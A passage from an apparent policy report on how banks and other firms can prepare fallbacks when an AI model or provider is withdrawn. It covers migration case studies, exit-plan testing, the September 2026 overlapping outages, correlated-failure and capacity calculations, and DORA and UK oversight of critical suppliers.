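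These are laboratory tasks, and software had tuned their prompts quite aggressively. Results from a working product are more reassuring. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how their company, Verint, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly to help call-centre staff answer customers. To adapt the old prompt to one of the new models, they tried rewriting it by hand, using Amazon's prompt-improvement tool, and using an automatic optimiser. None was clearly better than leaving the prompt alone. A firm could reasonably try its existing prompt first and focus on finding the cases where it fails.

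### Tools, fine-tuned models and data

Many firms use models as agents, which carry out a task in several steps using tools such as a search engine or a file editor. The software that connects the model to these tools and keeps track of the task is called a harness. When a firm switches models, the new model has to work in a harness that the firm built for the old one.

Recent measurements suggest that good models mostly maintain the quality of their work when moved to a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models, each in three harnesses, on 642 programming tasks. Accuracy barely changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one harness than in the other two. Cost varied more, with Kimi K3 using twice as much text per solved task in one harness as in another. *BankerToolBench*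 (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found modest differences in quality and large ones in running time between harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's engineers tested their own model in eight configurations and reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that it remained robust, though they had trained it on many kinds of harness with that aim.

Older models were more sensitive to the choice of harness. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent depending on the harness, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 stayed between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. A firm that falls back to an old or small model may therefore get worse results both because the model is weaker and because it works less well with unfamiliar tools.

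Which part of the harness the firm has invested in also seems to matter. *Harness Engineering* (2026) discusses an experiment in which better tools and long-term memory raised an agent's score by 3.3 and 5.6 points, while a new system prompt alone lowered it by 2.3. The improved harness also worked with four families of models. The paper treats these results as suggestive evidence that tools and memory carry over between models better than written instructions do.

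Small incompatibilities can prevent a switch to another model. Verint's product requires each answer in XML, a strict format that other software can read. Casey and colleagues rejected two open-weight models from OpenAI because the models could not produce XML consistently. A third model, Qwen3-32B, had the same trouble until the engineers added examples to the prompt. Kim found applications that could not switch just by changing the model's name, because the replacement rejected settings that the old model had accepted.

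Fine-tuned models are harder to replace. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on the firm's own examples, so that it learns, for example, how a bank classifies complaints. This training doesn't carry over to another model, so the firm has to repeat it on the replacement. In Kim's data, the median replacement added 6 lines of code where the application relied on prompts alone, 63 where it used agents or tools, 155 where it searched a store of documents, and 693 where it used a fine-tuned model. The last figure is rough because only 62 replacements involved fine-tuning, and line counts don't include the time spent on training. A firm with a fine-tuned model should at least keep its training examples somewhere the provider does not control.

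Applications that search documents need extra work. To make the documents searchable, the firm converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. Embeddings from one model generally don't work with another, so if the withdrawn service also produced the embeddings, the firm has to convert the whole collection again. It may also have to recover files and conversation histories stored with the provider. If the provider has withdrawn only one model, this should be fairly easy because the provider is still operating and can return them.

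Some firms must also consider where the new model runs. Verint's customers needed their data to stay in particular regions, and only one of Verint's five final candidates, Qwen3-32B, was available in all of those regions. Qwen3-32B could not process files, so Verint replaced one model with two.

### Checks, approval and staff

A firm must check that a substitute's answers are good enough before relying on it. Software engineers normally do this with a regression test, which checks that a program behaves the same after a change as it did before. *GenAIOps for GenAI Model-Agility* (2025) points out that a language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a simple comparison would report failures even when the answers are right. Somebody has to judge whether a differently worded answer is still correct.

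At Verint, the judge was mostly another language model, which the engineers first checked against human assessors. On the company's own test questions, this automatic grader passed 90.5 percent of the correct answers but also 37.5 percent of the wrong ones. Such errors make differences between models look smaller than they are. If c is the true share of correct answers, the grader passes a share of 0.905c + 0.375(1 − c), which rises by only 0.53 points for each point of real improvement. A 10-point fall in the grader's figure would mean a real fall of about 19 points. Casey and colleagues corrected for this with a Bayesian method that also allowed for the small number of answers people had graded by hand.

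Of eleven candidates that had passed Verint's internal vetting, two failed on format, three showed no reliable improvement in accuracy over the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, and one was too slow. The remaining five were more accurate than the old model. This is encouraging for planned exits, but Verint was replacing a cheap, ageing model with newer ones.

Verint's engineers could also send the old model the same requests as the candidates, because it was still running. After an emergency withdrawal, a firm can no longer query the original model, so it needs to have already saved a set of typical requests with the original's answers.

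The firm has to check more than the new model's accuracy. The new model may refuse requests that the old one accepted, or reveal information that the old one kept private. A model that assesses credit may treat some groups of applicants unfairly even if it is accurate overall. Skipping these checks would shorten t, but the firm might then replace a model that someone considers dangerous with one that nobody has checked for these problems.

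Programmers often seem to skip testing. Only 4.5 percent of the changes in Kim's study mentioned an evaluation or regression tests, and 11 percent added any automatic check.

Somebody in the firm then has to approve the new model. Verint considers only models that have already passed reviews for bias, privacy, licensing and cost, and those reviews ruled out many candidates before testing began. A bank would need similar approvals from its risk and legal departments. It should probably get them in advance, because a committee that normally meets once a month could easily take longer than the engineers' work. Corporate Compliance Insights similarly argues that a bank must decide before an incident who has the authority to shut down its AI.

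Staff also have to adjust. An employee who checks the model's letters learns its typical mistakes, and the fallback model will make different ones. If the fallback is weaker, staff have to check its work more carefully, which may be difficult for anyone in the habit of accepting the model's output. If people are the fallback, they need regular practice at doing the work by hand.

### How long switches have taken

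In Kim's study, providers had usually announced a model's retirement at least two months ahead, yet an estimated 82 percent of replacements came after the model had shut down. The median replacement came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the late replacements, 9 percent came within a week and 55 percent within three months.

A bank would presumably move faster than this. Kim studied public code, some of which nobody was actively using, and only 40 percent of the late changes that the coders checked fixed something broken in production. But the data omit applications that nobody ever fixed, which creates a bias in the other direction.

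The effect of notice is more relevant to emergencies. When OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would close its Assistants API, only about 13 percent of the replacements came late, compared with 89 percent for Anthropic's models, which had 60 to 114 days' notice. Part of the difference may be because replacing the Assistants API meant rewriting code, which required planning. Still, people seem to prepare when they have a distant and definite deadline, and an emergency withdrawal doesn't give them one.

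Experience helped only a little. Among 85 projects that lost models more than once, 73 percent of changes were late both times, although repairs came sooner after the later losses.

Among these programmers' changes that named the new model, only 8 percent made the harder switch to a different provider, and another 16 percent added a second provider alongside the first. Most of the rest stayed with the company that had retired their model. The study is therefore mainly evidence about the easiest fallback, and programmers were late with it despite plenty of warning.

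Company reports suggest that switching carefully to a new model takes weeks. Tursio, a software company, runs a set of tests on the new model, rewrites the prompts that fail, and repeats this until every test passes. According to *Prompt Migration* (2025), Tursio's first switch took a couple of months, and this method cut the time to a couple of weeks. Casey and colleagues report that Verint's products lose their underlying model roughly every 12 months.

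Preparation takes up almost all of this time, and a firm can do it while the original model is still running. An engineer might call a fallback cold if the firm has only identified it, warm if the firm has signed the contract and finished the checks, and hot if it already handles some of the firm's requests every day. The time t is likely to be weeks or months for a cold fallback, but could be minutes for a hot one if the second provider can take the extra requests. A warm fallback goes out of date because the firm keeps changing its prompts and the provider eventually retires the substitute model too.

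### From a discussion exercise to a live cutover

The simplest test is a discussion exercise. Someone tells managers that the provider has just switched off the model, and they talk through what they would do. It takes one afternoon and often exposes gaps, such as two departments that each expect the other to call the provider. It produces guesses about t and q, not measurements.

A firm can get a decent estimate of q by sending the fallback a few hundred stored requests and comparing its answers with the original's, much as Verint did. This test is cheap enough to repeat every month. But the stored requests may be out of date, and a few hundred do not show whether the fallback could handle a full day's work.

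Running the fallback in the background solves part of that problem. The gateway sends a copy of each live request to the second model, and the firm records the answers without using them. This shows how the fallback performs on current work and at full volume, but the firm pays for both models. Agents are awkward to test this way because they may send emails or change records, and the firm does not want those actions to happen twice.

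In a partial cutover, the fallback does real work for a small share of customers, perhaps one in twenty. Customers will complain if the answers are bad, and staff learn how the new model behaves. The firm measures q well and keeps the fallback hot at the same time. It learns less about t, because engineers set up the arrangement without time pressure.

Only a full live cutover measures both t and q. The firm blocks its own access to the main model, ideally without telling staff in advance, and runs on the fallback long enough to see what breaks. An hour may be enough to measure t, but the test should probably last several days to measure q, because the firm discovers some errors only when a customer disputes a decision. The firm can switch back to the main model if things go badly, so the test is safer than a real withdrawal but somewhat less realistic.

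The test should match the kind of withdrawal the firm is worried about. Blocking one model doesn't show engineers what would happen if the firm lost the whole provider. To rehearse a class-wide withdrawal, they would have to block every comparable model, including the fallback provider's, and see how the firm manages with weaker models, scorecards and people.

Banks already accept some tests on live systems. DORA requires the most important banks to let outside "ethical hackers" attack their live systems at least once every three years. Anneli Tuominen, a member of the supervisory board of the European Central Bank (ECB), reports that more than 80 banking groups have received notice of such tests. In *Upgrading banks' capacity to deal with digital risks* (2026), she describes them as a way to find weaknesses that ordinary technical tests miss. The tests concern break-ins, not exits, but they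 show that a regulator can ask a bank to take a risk with its working systems.

Supervisors can also test many banks at once. The ECB ran its first stress test on cyberattacks in 2024. According to Reuters' *ECB's cyber security test shows 'room for improvement' for banks* (2024), the first improvement the ECB wanted was in how banks would keep their business running after a hack.

### How ready banks are

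Most of the evidence on readiness concerns information technology in general. The ECB directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and collects a register of their outsourcing contracts. Its *Outsourcing register* (2024) covers 109 banks, which had 10,427 contracts with outside companies for critical functions at the end of 2022. The banks described 20 percent of these contracts as impossible to bring back in-house and 5 percent, or 529 contracts, as impossible to give to another supplier. The banks also judged that 12 percent of all their critical contracts, including those with companies in the same group, did not comply with the EBA's guidelines.

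These figures predate DORA and most banks' use of language models. They also depend on what each bank meant by "impossible", which might be anything from a legal obstacle to a very high cost.

In 2024 the ECB reviewed outsourcing at ten large banks and examined a sample of their contracts. The ECB's *Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP* (2025), the report on its yearly assessment of banks, says the review found deficiencies in exit strategies and business continuity, similar to those found in a 2023 exercise. A further review would cover 13 more banks. Ten banks is a small sample, and the ECB may have chosen ones it was already worried about. In the yearly assessment, which covered 105 banks, technology risk had the worst average score of any category, at 3.03 on a scale where 4 is the worst.

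Bentzien (2026), in *EZB*, reports that the 2026 assessment covered 108 banks and also found deficiencies in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers and technology controls at 92 percent of them. Because the figure combines three subjects, it does not show how many banks had bad exit plans. A bank with an excellent exit plan could still be in the 92 percent because of weak passwords.

Evidence about AI in particular comes mainly from opinion surveys. For its *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products, surveyed 230 American banking professionals in April 2026. It asked them, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" About 38 percent chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and 34 percent chose kill-switch protocols, which are procedures for shutting down a model. The other two options were compensating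 customers and preparing for attacks.

Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that the 34 percent were saying such protocols "aren't in place", and Crosman (2026), in *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, added the two answers together for the headline. The question supports neither of these stronger claims, because it made respondents choose their bank's weakest area out of four, and someone at a well-prepared bank still had to pick one. The respondents were also individuals rather than banks, and several may work for the same bank.

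The survey suggests that many people in banking have doubts about their ability to stop a model. Stopping a model is a different skill from coping without one, but the two are related, because a bank that has never switched off its model has presumably never run a live cutover either. When asked which dependency creates the greatest systemic risk for their AI, 21 percent of respondents named the lack of an exit strategy. The most common answer, at 37 percent, was dependence on external data.

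Grant Thornton (2026), a consultancy, surveyed 950 business executives and found that banks were more likely than any other industry to say their AI controls were untested. Banks may be behind on testing, or they may be more willing to admit it because their regulators keep asking. Neither survey measured how long a bank would take to replace a model, or how much of the work it could continue in the meantime.

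### Whether exit plans are just paperwork

Critics of exit planning argue that firms write the plans for their supervisors and would never carry them out. Some of the evidence supports this. Banks call 529 of their contracts impossible to substitute, and a plan for leaving one of these could hardly be carried out. A firm can also pass a discussion exercise without having signed anything with an alternative supplier or sent it a request.

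Microsoft's *Managing concentration risk and exit requirements* describes a full departure from a major provider as complex and "unlikely in practice" for a bank that has built its operations around that provider. In Microsoft's reading, regulators accept this and want proportionate, well-tested plans rather than perfect exits. Microsoft sells cloud and AI services to banks, so it has an obvious interest in persuading them that they don't need to be able to leave. But the practical point is fair, since moving a whole bank from one cloud company to another could take years.

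Supervisors reply that they check banks' preparations. Tuominen concedes that some banks are behind on renegotiating contracts and planning for continuity, and says that the ECB will use on-site inspections to see whether they have caught up. Europa Press' *El BCE alerta de que el golpe geopolítico tardará en aflorar* (2026) reports that more inspections of outside suppliers will follow. However, critics can point to figures in the same article. The ECB halved the number of new corrective measures it imposed in 2026, in an effort to concentrate on severe risks, and only 12 percent of them concerned operational risk, the category that includes technology. Inspections can identify a bank that has no plan, but they do not show whether an existing plan would work.

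Denmark's central bank has a more concrete proposal. In the same magazine as Tuominen's article, its assistant governor Peter Storgaard describes an emergency system for the whole banking sector, with a secure store of customers' deposit data and separate platforms for basic payments. He wants such arrangements to be "usable, tested and ready". The system would keep only the services society needs most, so the central bank is in effect accepting a low q for each bank in exchange for a short t.

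The criticism that exit plans are just paperwork applies less to AI models than to cloud computing. Replacing a model changes one component, whereas a bank that leaves its cloud company has to move nearly everything it runs. Verint replaced a model in a service that handles millions of chats a month. Fine-tuned models and complicated agents are harder to replace, but even then a bank can test how well it copes without the model by blocking it for an afternoon.

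## When many firms need their fallback at once

A bank that tests its exit plan by blocking its main model for an afternoon learns how it would cope if it alone lost that model. Other firms are still using the main model, so the second provider has room for one more customer. In an emergency withdrawal, thousands of firms would switch in the same hour, many of them to the same few providers. Most of their exit plans could then fail for lack of capacity, even if all of them had passed their tests.

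Many firms' exit plans can fail at once if the original service and the fallback depend on the same data centre or network, if the fallback providers run out of computing capacity, or if the withdrawal also covers the fallback model. No withdrawal has yet been large enough to test all of this, but overlapping outages one morning in September 2026 give some idea of the first two problems.

### The outages of September 3, 2026

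On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed for some of their users within a few hours, and users of Google's Gemini reported trouble too. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) points out in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down at once. Something similar happened one morning in June 2024, when ChatGPT was down for almost three hours while Claude and Perplexity, an AI search service, failed more briefly (Tech Newsday, *AI meltdown*, 2024).

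All times below are Pacific. WIRED reported the times for the first three services from the companies' status pages and statements. The times for Gemini come from *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. | An infrastructure problem |
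| Grok | 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 8:17 a.m., with more errors later | A routing error |
| Gemini | About 7:45 a.m. | About 8:15 a.m. | None; Google confirmed no incident |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, calculated that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, from the start of ChatGPT's errors until Claude's recovery. That is probably an overestimate, because OpenAI's routing error lasted only 34 minutes. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second spell of errors, but ChatGPT seems to have worked for many people in between.

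Some models kept working. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's status log, includes what Anthropic called an exhaustive list of the affected models: Mythos and Fable 5.1, Mythos and Fable 5, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. The smaller Sonnet and Haiku models were not on it, though WIRED noticed that Sonnet 5 seemed to have brief trouble shortly after 9 a.m. A firm that planned to fall back from Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8 would have lost both, and Opus 4.8 was one of the last two models to recover. A firm that fell back to Haiku could probably have carried on with weaker answers.

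Having several providers did not always help either. Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from more than one company, also failed that morning and blamed its failure on problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

### Whether the outages had a common cause

The major cloud and network companies do not seem to have caused the outages at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, although people usually suspect a shared provider when several internet services fail together. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* found that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had reported no downtime. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, told ITPro that its services were operating normally.

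A shared computing supplier is a better candidate for the cause of the Claude and Grok outages. SpaceXAI, the Elon Musk company that develops Grok, apologised to unnamed "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic, which develops Claude, is such a partner because it agreed in May to rent computers in Memphis from SpaceX. Claude's trouble began seven minutes before Grok's.

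A shared fault is the most likely explanation for these two failures, but nobody has confirmed it. Anthropic had taken all the capacity of one Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, so Grok presumably ran on other machines, and a shared fault would have to have affected both sets of machines.

OpenAI's routing error started 80 minutes after Claude's trouble, and OpenAI did not mention Memphis. Some people on the social network X suggested that the first two outages had caused the third, because users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of events fits this theory. The numbers fit less well. Gândul, a Romanian news outlet, gave the highest number of American complaints that each service drew on Downdetector, a website that counts users' reports of problems:

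| Service | Reports at the peak | Time of the peak (Pacific) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | About 1,400 | 6:45 a.m. |
| Claude | 1,417 | 7:56 a.m. |
| ChatGPT | Almost 38,000 | 8:00 a.m. |
| Gemini | About 435 | 8:03 a.m. |

Users switching from Claude and Grok probably explain little of ChatGPT's failure. If complaints are even a rough guide to the number of users, everyone who switched would have been a small addition to ChatGPT's ordinary traffic. Complaints may be a poor guide, though, because one programmer running a team of AI agents sends far more requests than someone asking for a recipe. A surge could also have triggered the routing error, and OpenAI did not say what caused it.

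It is more plausible that users moved from ChatGPT to Gemini and Claude. Gemini's half-hour of trouble fell almost exactly within ChatGPT's 34-minute outage, and ChatGPT has enough users to strain a competitor if even a few percent of them leave at once. Complaints about Claude also peaked 13 minutes after ChatGPT failed, an hour and a half into Claude's own outage. But some people who complained about Gemini may have read that AI services were down and assumed a slow answer was part of the problem.

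IBTimes Australia found that none of the companies had published a detailed explanation by the next day. OpenAI has since added a write-up to its page on the incident. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that a company can't judge how likely such overlapping failures are to happen again unless the cause is clear. This matters to a bank choosing a fallback provider, because a fallback is less useful the more likely it is to fail at the same time as the main provider.

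### Shared data centres, networks and chips

A firm that uses Claude and keeps Grok in reserve is less diversified than it seems, because under the Memphis arrangement its main provider depends partly on the goodwill of its backup provider, a competitor. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists SpaceXAI as the owner of that data centre's chips and Anthropic as their user, and estimates that the site has the computing power of 276,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing for its share sale, which also covers a second Memphis site. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice.

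Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) had reported the lease in May, but a customer would need to know which Claude models run in Memphis and whether they could run elsewhere if the site failed. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a fault in Memphis would not necessarily stop all its services. DORA requires a bank to consider whether its suppliers are closely connected, but a bank could do this honestly and still not know which machines run the AI service it uses.

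Network problems can also disrupt a move to a fallback. On July 23, 2026, ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API gave errors for almost seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the fault to an infrastructure company whose maintenance system had wrongly removed network routes. OpenAI's engineers moved traffic away from the affected region, and the services began to recover. Then the infrastructure company's automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with requests, switched on in other regions and dropped legitimate traffic. A mass switch from one AI provider to another would also produce a sudden flood of requests, which a similar system could mistake for an attack.

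Most providers also buy chips from the same few designers. Epoch AI believes all the chips in Colossus 1 are Nvidia's. A serious security flaw in a common chip, or in the software that runs it, could force several providers to take machines out of service in the same week. A firm would find this dependence very hard to avoid.

### Illustration: two services that each fail 1 percent of the time

Suppose a firm has a main AI service and a fallback, and each is unavailable 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down together for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Even a modest shared cause of failure can increase that time substantially.

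Now suppose that a tenth of each service's downtime comes from a cause they share, such as a data centre. The shared cause stops both services for 0.001 of the time. The other nine-tenths of each service's downtime is still independent, and those failures coincide for 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. In total, both services are down for 0.001081 of the time, or about nine and a half hours a year. The firm loses both services about eleven times as often as it would if all the failures were independent.

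In general, if each service is down for a share *p* of the time and a share *β* of that downtime has a common cause, both are down for about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

The first term is usually much larger. In the example, it accounts for 93 percent of the time that both services are down, so adding a third provider would hardly help if it depended on the same data centre.

A less reliable fallback can be the better choice. Suppose the firm replaces its fallback with one that is down 5 percent of the time but shares nothing with the main service. Both would be down together for 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 of the time, or about 4.4 hours a year, which is less than half as long as before. An open-weight model on the firm's own computers might be such a fallback, although its work would be weaker.

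No one knows the value of *β* for the leading AI services, and one morning of outages is not enough to estimate it. An estimate based on outages would also be a poor guide to government withdrawals. If a government withdraws one developer's model because of a defect specific to it, competitors' models stay available, but if it withdraws a whole class of models, *β* is 1 for any two models in that class.

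### Illustration: a provider with 40 percent of demand is withdrawn

Even a fallback that shares nothing with the original needs computers to run on. Suppose all AI customers together need 100 units of work a day. One provider does 40 units, and its competitors do the other 60 while running at 80 percent of their capacity. At full capacity the competitors could do 75 units (60 ÷ 0.8), so they have room for 15 more.

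If a government withdraws all of the first provider's models, 40 units of work need a new provider. Competitors can absorb 15 of those units, or 37.5 percent.

Let *s* be the share of demand that loses its provider and *u* the share of their capacity that the remaining providers already use. The share of displaced work they can absorb, up to a maximum of 100 percent, is

(1 − *s*)(1 − *u*) ÷ (*su*).

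| Share of demand displaced | Others at 60% of capacity | Others at 80% of capacity | Others at 90% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 44% |
| 40% | 100% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 60% | 44% | 17% | 7% |

If 40 percent of demand is displaced, the other providers can absorb all of it only if they were running at no more than 60 percent of capacity. Few companies would leave two-fifths of such expensive machines idle in case a competitor has to shut down.

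For the bank in the earlier example, the second provider's model produced 342 usable loan assessments a day in a test. If only 37.5 percent of the bank's requests got through, the model would produce about 128. The test was accurate, but only for a day when nobody else needed the same machines.

### Why the real shortage could be larger or smaller

The calculation assumes that an overloaded provider serves as many requests as it can and turns away the rest. Real systems often do worse. In another incident, OpenAI lost one copy of a database during maintenance, and the remaining copies could not handle the full workload. Requests slowed down or failed, which made the system's stored answers less useful and added to the load. Customers' software can increase the load too, by automatically resending every failed request.

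AI providers have also struggled with ordinary load. The Next Web's *Claude outage hits multiple models again* describes users receiving an "overloaded" error on a Monday morning in August 2026, when no competitor had withdrawn anything. On June 16, a few days after Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, some users of OpenAI's Codex got errors for about three hours saying their chosen model was at capacity, according to IsDown's *Codex "Selected Model is at Capacity" Error* (2026). Only the timing suggests that customers leaving Anthropic caused these errors, and capacity errors also occur in quiet weeks.

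Firms can improve the outlook by reducing or delaying some of their demand for AI. A firm can postpone a monthly report, run work at night, or stop using AI for tasks that barely justified the cost. It can also send easy tasks to small models, which need much less computing power for each answer.

More importantly, an order to withdraw a model leaves the computers intact, whereas in Memphis the machines were unavailable. If the order covers only one model, the provider can use the same machines for its older models, perhaps within hours, and there may be no shortage at all. If it covers everything the provider offers, the cloud companies that own many of the machines could rent them to its competitors. Those competitors would need contracts, and engineers would have to install and check their models on unfamiliar hardware, which would probably take days at the very least. The original provider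 might also refuse to give up a lease it hopes to need again next month.

Until then, somebody has to decide who gets the 15 units. Providers would serve their existing customers first, then newcomers who had paid to reserve capacity. A bank with a reservation could get the capacity it needs, but only by moving ahead of a hospital or retailer without one. Reservations reduce the total shortage only if the provider keeps extra machines ready for them.

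### When the withdrawal covers the fallback too

Spare capacity does not help in a class-wide withdrawal, which removes the fallback model along with the original. An individual firm can also lose both at once if its fallback is unintentionally the same model. Developers often sell a model both directly and through cloud companies, so a firm may have two contracts and two separate connections to one model. That arrangement works well in an outage but is useless when the developer or a government withdraws the model.

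Several leading developers also answer to the same government. The American order of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's models, but OpenAI restricted its release of GPT-5.6 in the same month. If a European bank uses one American provider as its main supplier and another as its fallback, decisions in Washington could affect both.

Even the fallbacks that survive a class-wide withdrawal may not be enough for every firm. Temporary workers become scarce when many firms need them at once, whereas ordinary software on a firm's own machines does not. A bank that plans to hire temporary loan officers from an agency should consider that other banks in the same city may have named the same agency in their plans.

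### What authorities know about shared dependence

Financial authorities have worried about this for several years. In a 2024 article for the ECB, *The rise of artificial intelligence*, Leitner, Singh and colleagues warned that concentration among AI suppliers could make operational failures worse and create "too-big-to-fail externalities". "Too big to fail" usually describes banks that a government feels it must rescue. Applied to an AI model, it could mean that so many firms depend on the model that the authorities hesitate to let anyone switch it off.

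The ECB returned to the subject on November 18, 2026, with Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that the same technology can expose financial firms to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. One bank might use a model to detect fraud while another uses the same model to assess loans. Their supervisors would see two unrelated systems, but both would stop on the same day if the model failed.

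Two days earlier, the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, had told a conference in Frankfurt that the concentration of critical technology suppliers carried systemic risks, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026). Income Magazine's *BCE*, relaying a Reuters report, gives ECB figures for outside suppliers in general, which were the source of about a third of cyber incidents at euro-area banks from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The same ECB report acknowledged that large suppliers can make banks safer because they have expertise and early access to the best AI models. A bank that moves to a large provider may therefore fail less often on its own but more often at the same time as other banks.

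The best British figures on AI suppliers come from a 2024 survey of financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates those firms' conduct. The three most commonly named AI model providers accounted for 44 percent of all the model providers that firms named, and the top three cloud providers for 73 percent of the cloud providers named. These percentages count mentions rather than work done, so they do not show how much would stop if one supplier disappeared. The Bank's AI Consortium, where it meets people from the industry, has since discussed how provider concentration affects market stability, according to Raconteur's report on its minutes.

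In August 2026 the rating agency Moody's called this problem "systemic dependency". It warned that an outage at one major provider could spread quickly across customers and industries, according to the British newspaper Eastern Eye. Moody's also thought that dominant AI companies could raise their prices. It said banks have some protection because they are experienced at negotiating technology contracts, keep control of their own data, and can use open-source models or work with several providers.

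These precautions are sensible for a single bank, but partnerships with several providers help the sector much less if every bank's second choice is the same company. The outages three or four weeks later were short, and Monitor remarked that the world had not stopped, but a withdrawal lasting weeks would be a much harder test.

### Which suppliers the authorities oversee

When many financial firms depend on a technology supplier, the EU and the United Kingdom can designate it as a critical third party and oversee it directly. In the EU, the three agencies that write standards for banking, insurance and securities markets published their first list of designated suppliers under DORA in November 2025. They considered how badly a supplier's failure would affect financial services, how important its customers are, how far those customers rely on it for critical or important functions, and how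 hard it would be to replace.

The list has 19 names, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and Accenture. It doesn't include OpenAI, Anthropic or any other company whose main business is developing AI models. But Google and Microsoft do develop models, and the overseers could presumably examine a model that a bank rents through either company's cloud services.

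The agencies relied on registers of contracts that firms submitted in 2025, when many banks were still experimenting with language models. The agencies must update the list every year, so an AI developer could be added as banks use its models more. A supplier can also ask to be added. But where a bank uses a model through another company, the developer may appear in the register only as a subcontractor.

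The UK Treasury can designate suppliers as critical third parties, and it did so in July 2026. It may designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption of the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA then oversee the supplier.

### What oversight can compel

The EU's overseers can demand documents from a designated supplier, investigate it and inspect its premises. If it refuses, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. They can only recommend changes to how it runs its business. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow the recommendations or explain why not, and the overseers can publicise a refusal.

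Under Article 42 of DORA, national supervisors have a stronger power over the customers. If a designated supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, they can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of the service or end their contracts. In effect, they could withdraw an AI service from the whole financial sector while it stayed available to everyone else. The article requires them to give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. This allows an orderly exit, but it would be a slow way to deal with a model that someone already considers dangerous.

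British regulators can go further and direct the supplier itself to do something or stop doing it. Their rules also require the supplier to prepare for the end of any service the financial system depends on, including help with transferring the service to someone else. A hosted model is difficult to transfer, though, because the developer is unlikely to give its weights to a competitor.

Neither regime solves the capacity problem. The EU's overseers could recommend that a designated provider keep spare machines for its competitors' customers, but they couldn't order it to. British regulators might try to use their power of direction to require it, though that would stretch a regime that concerns the resilience of a supplier's own services. Neither British nor EU regulators can lift a US order against an American company.

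Supervisors could at least find out how many firms are counting on the same fallback. On the EU's standard register form, a bank reports whether it has identified an alternative to each supplier that supports a critical or important function, and can name the alternative. Supervisors could count how many banks name each fallback provider for AI services and compare that number with what the provider could realistically take on.

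## How a working fallback changes a firm's reasons to oppose withdrawal

When someone withdraws a model, a firm with a working fallback loses much less than a firm without one, provided the fallback has enough capacity for its requests. The firm should therefore have less reason to fight the withdrawal. This argument is plausible for an ordinary deployer that loses one model for a few weeks. It fails if the fallback becomes unavailable too, and it doesn't cover the companies with the most to lose, which are also the most likely to organise opposition.

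### Which groups organise

The economist Mancur Olson explained in the dictionary entry *collective action* (2008) why groups often fail to act on an interest that all their members share. If the farmers who grow a certain crop win a tariff on imports, the price rises for all of them, including those who paid nothing towards the lobbying. One farmer's dues hardly affect whether the tariff passes, so a self-interested farmer keeps the money. The problem is worse in larger groups, because each of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit from its own contribution, while each of a million gets a millionth. Two large firms in the same industry are much more likely to act, because each may gain enough to justify lobbying alone.

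A model's continued availability is a shared benefit of this sort, though Olson was not writing about AI. If lobbying persuades a government to leave a model running, every deployer can keep using it, including those that did not contribute to the lobbying. In an invented example, a withdrawal would cost two industries €100 million each. In one, five companies would lose €20 million each. In the other, 10,000 shops would lose €10,000 each. If a campaign certain to stop the withdrawal cost €1 million, any of the five companies would gain by paying for it alone, but no shop would.

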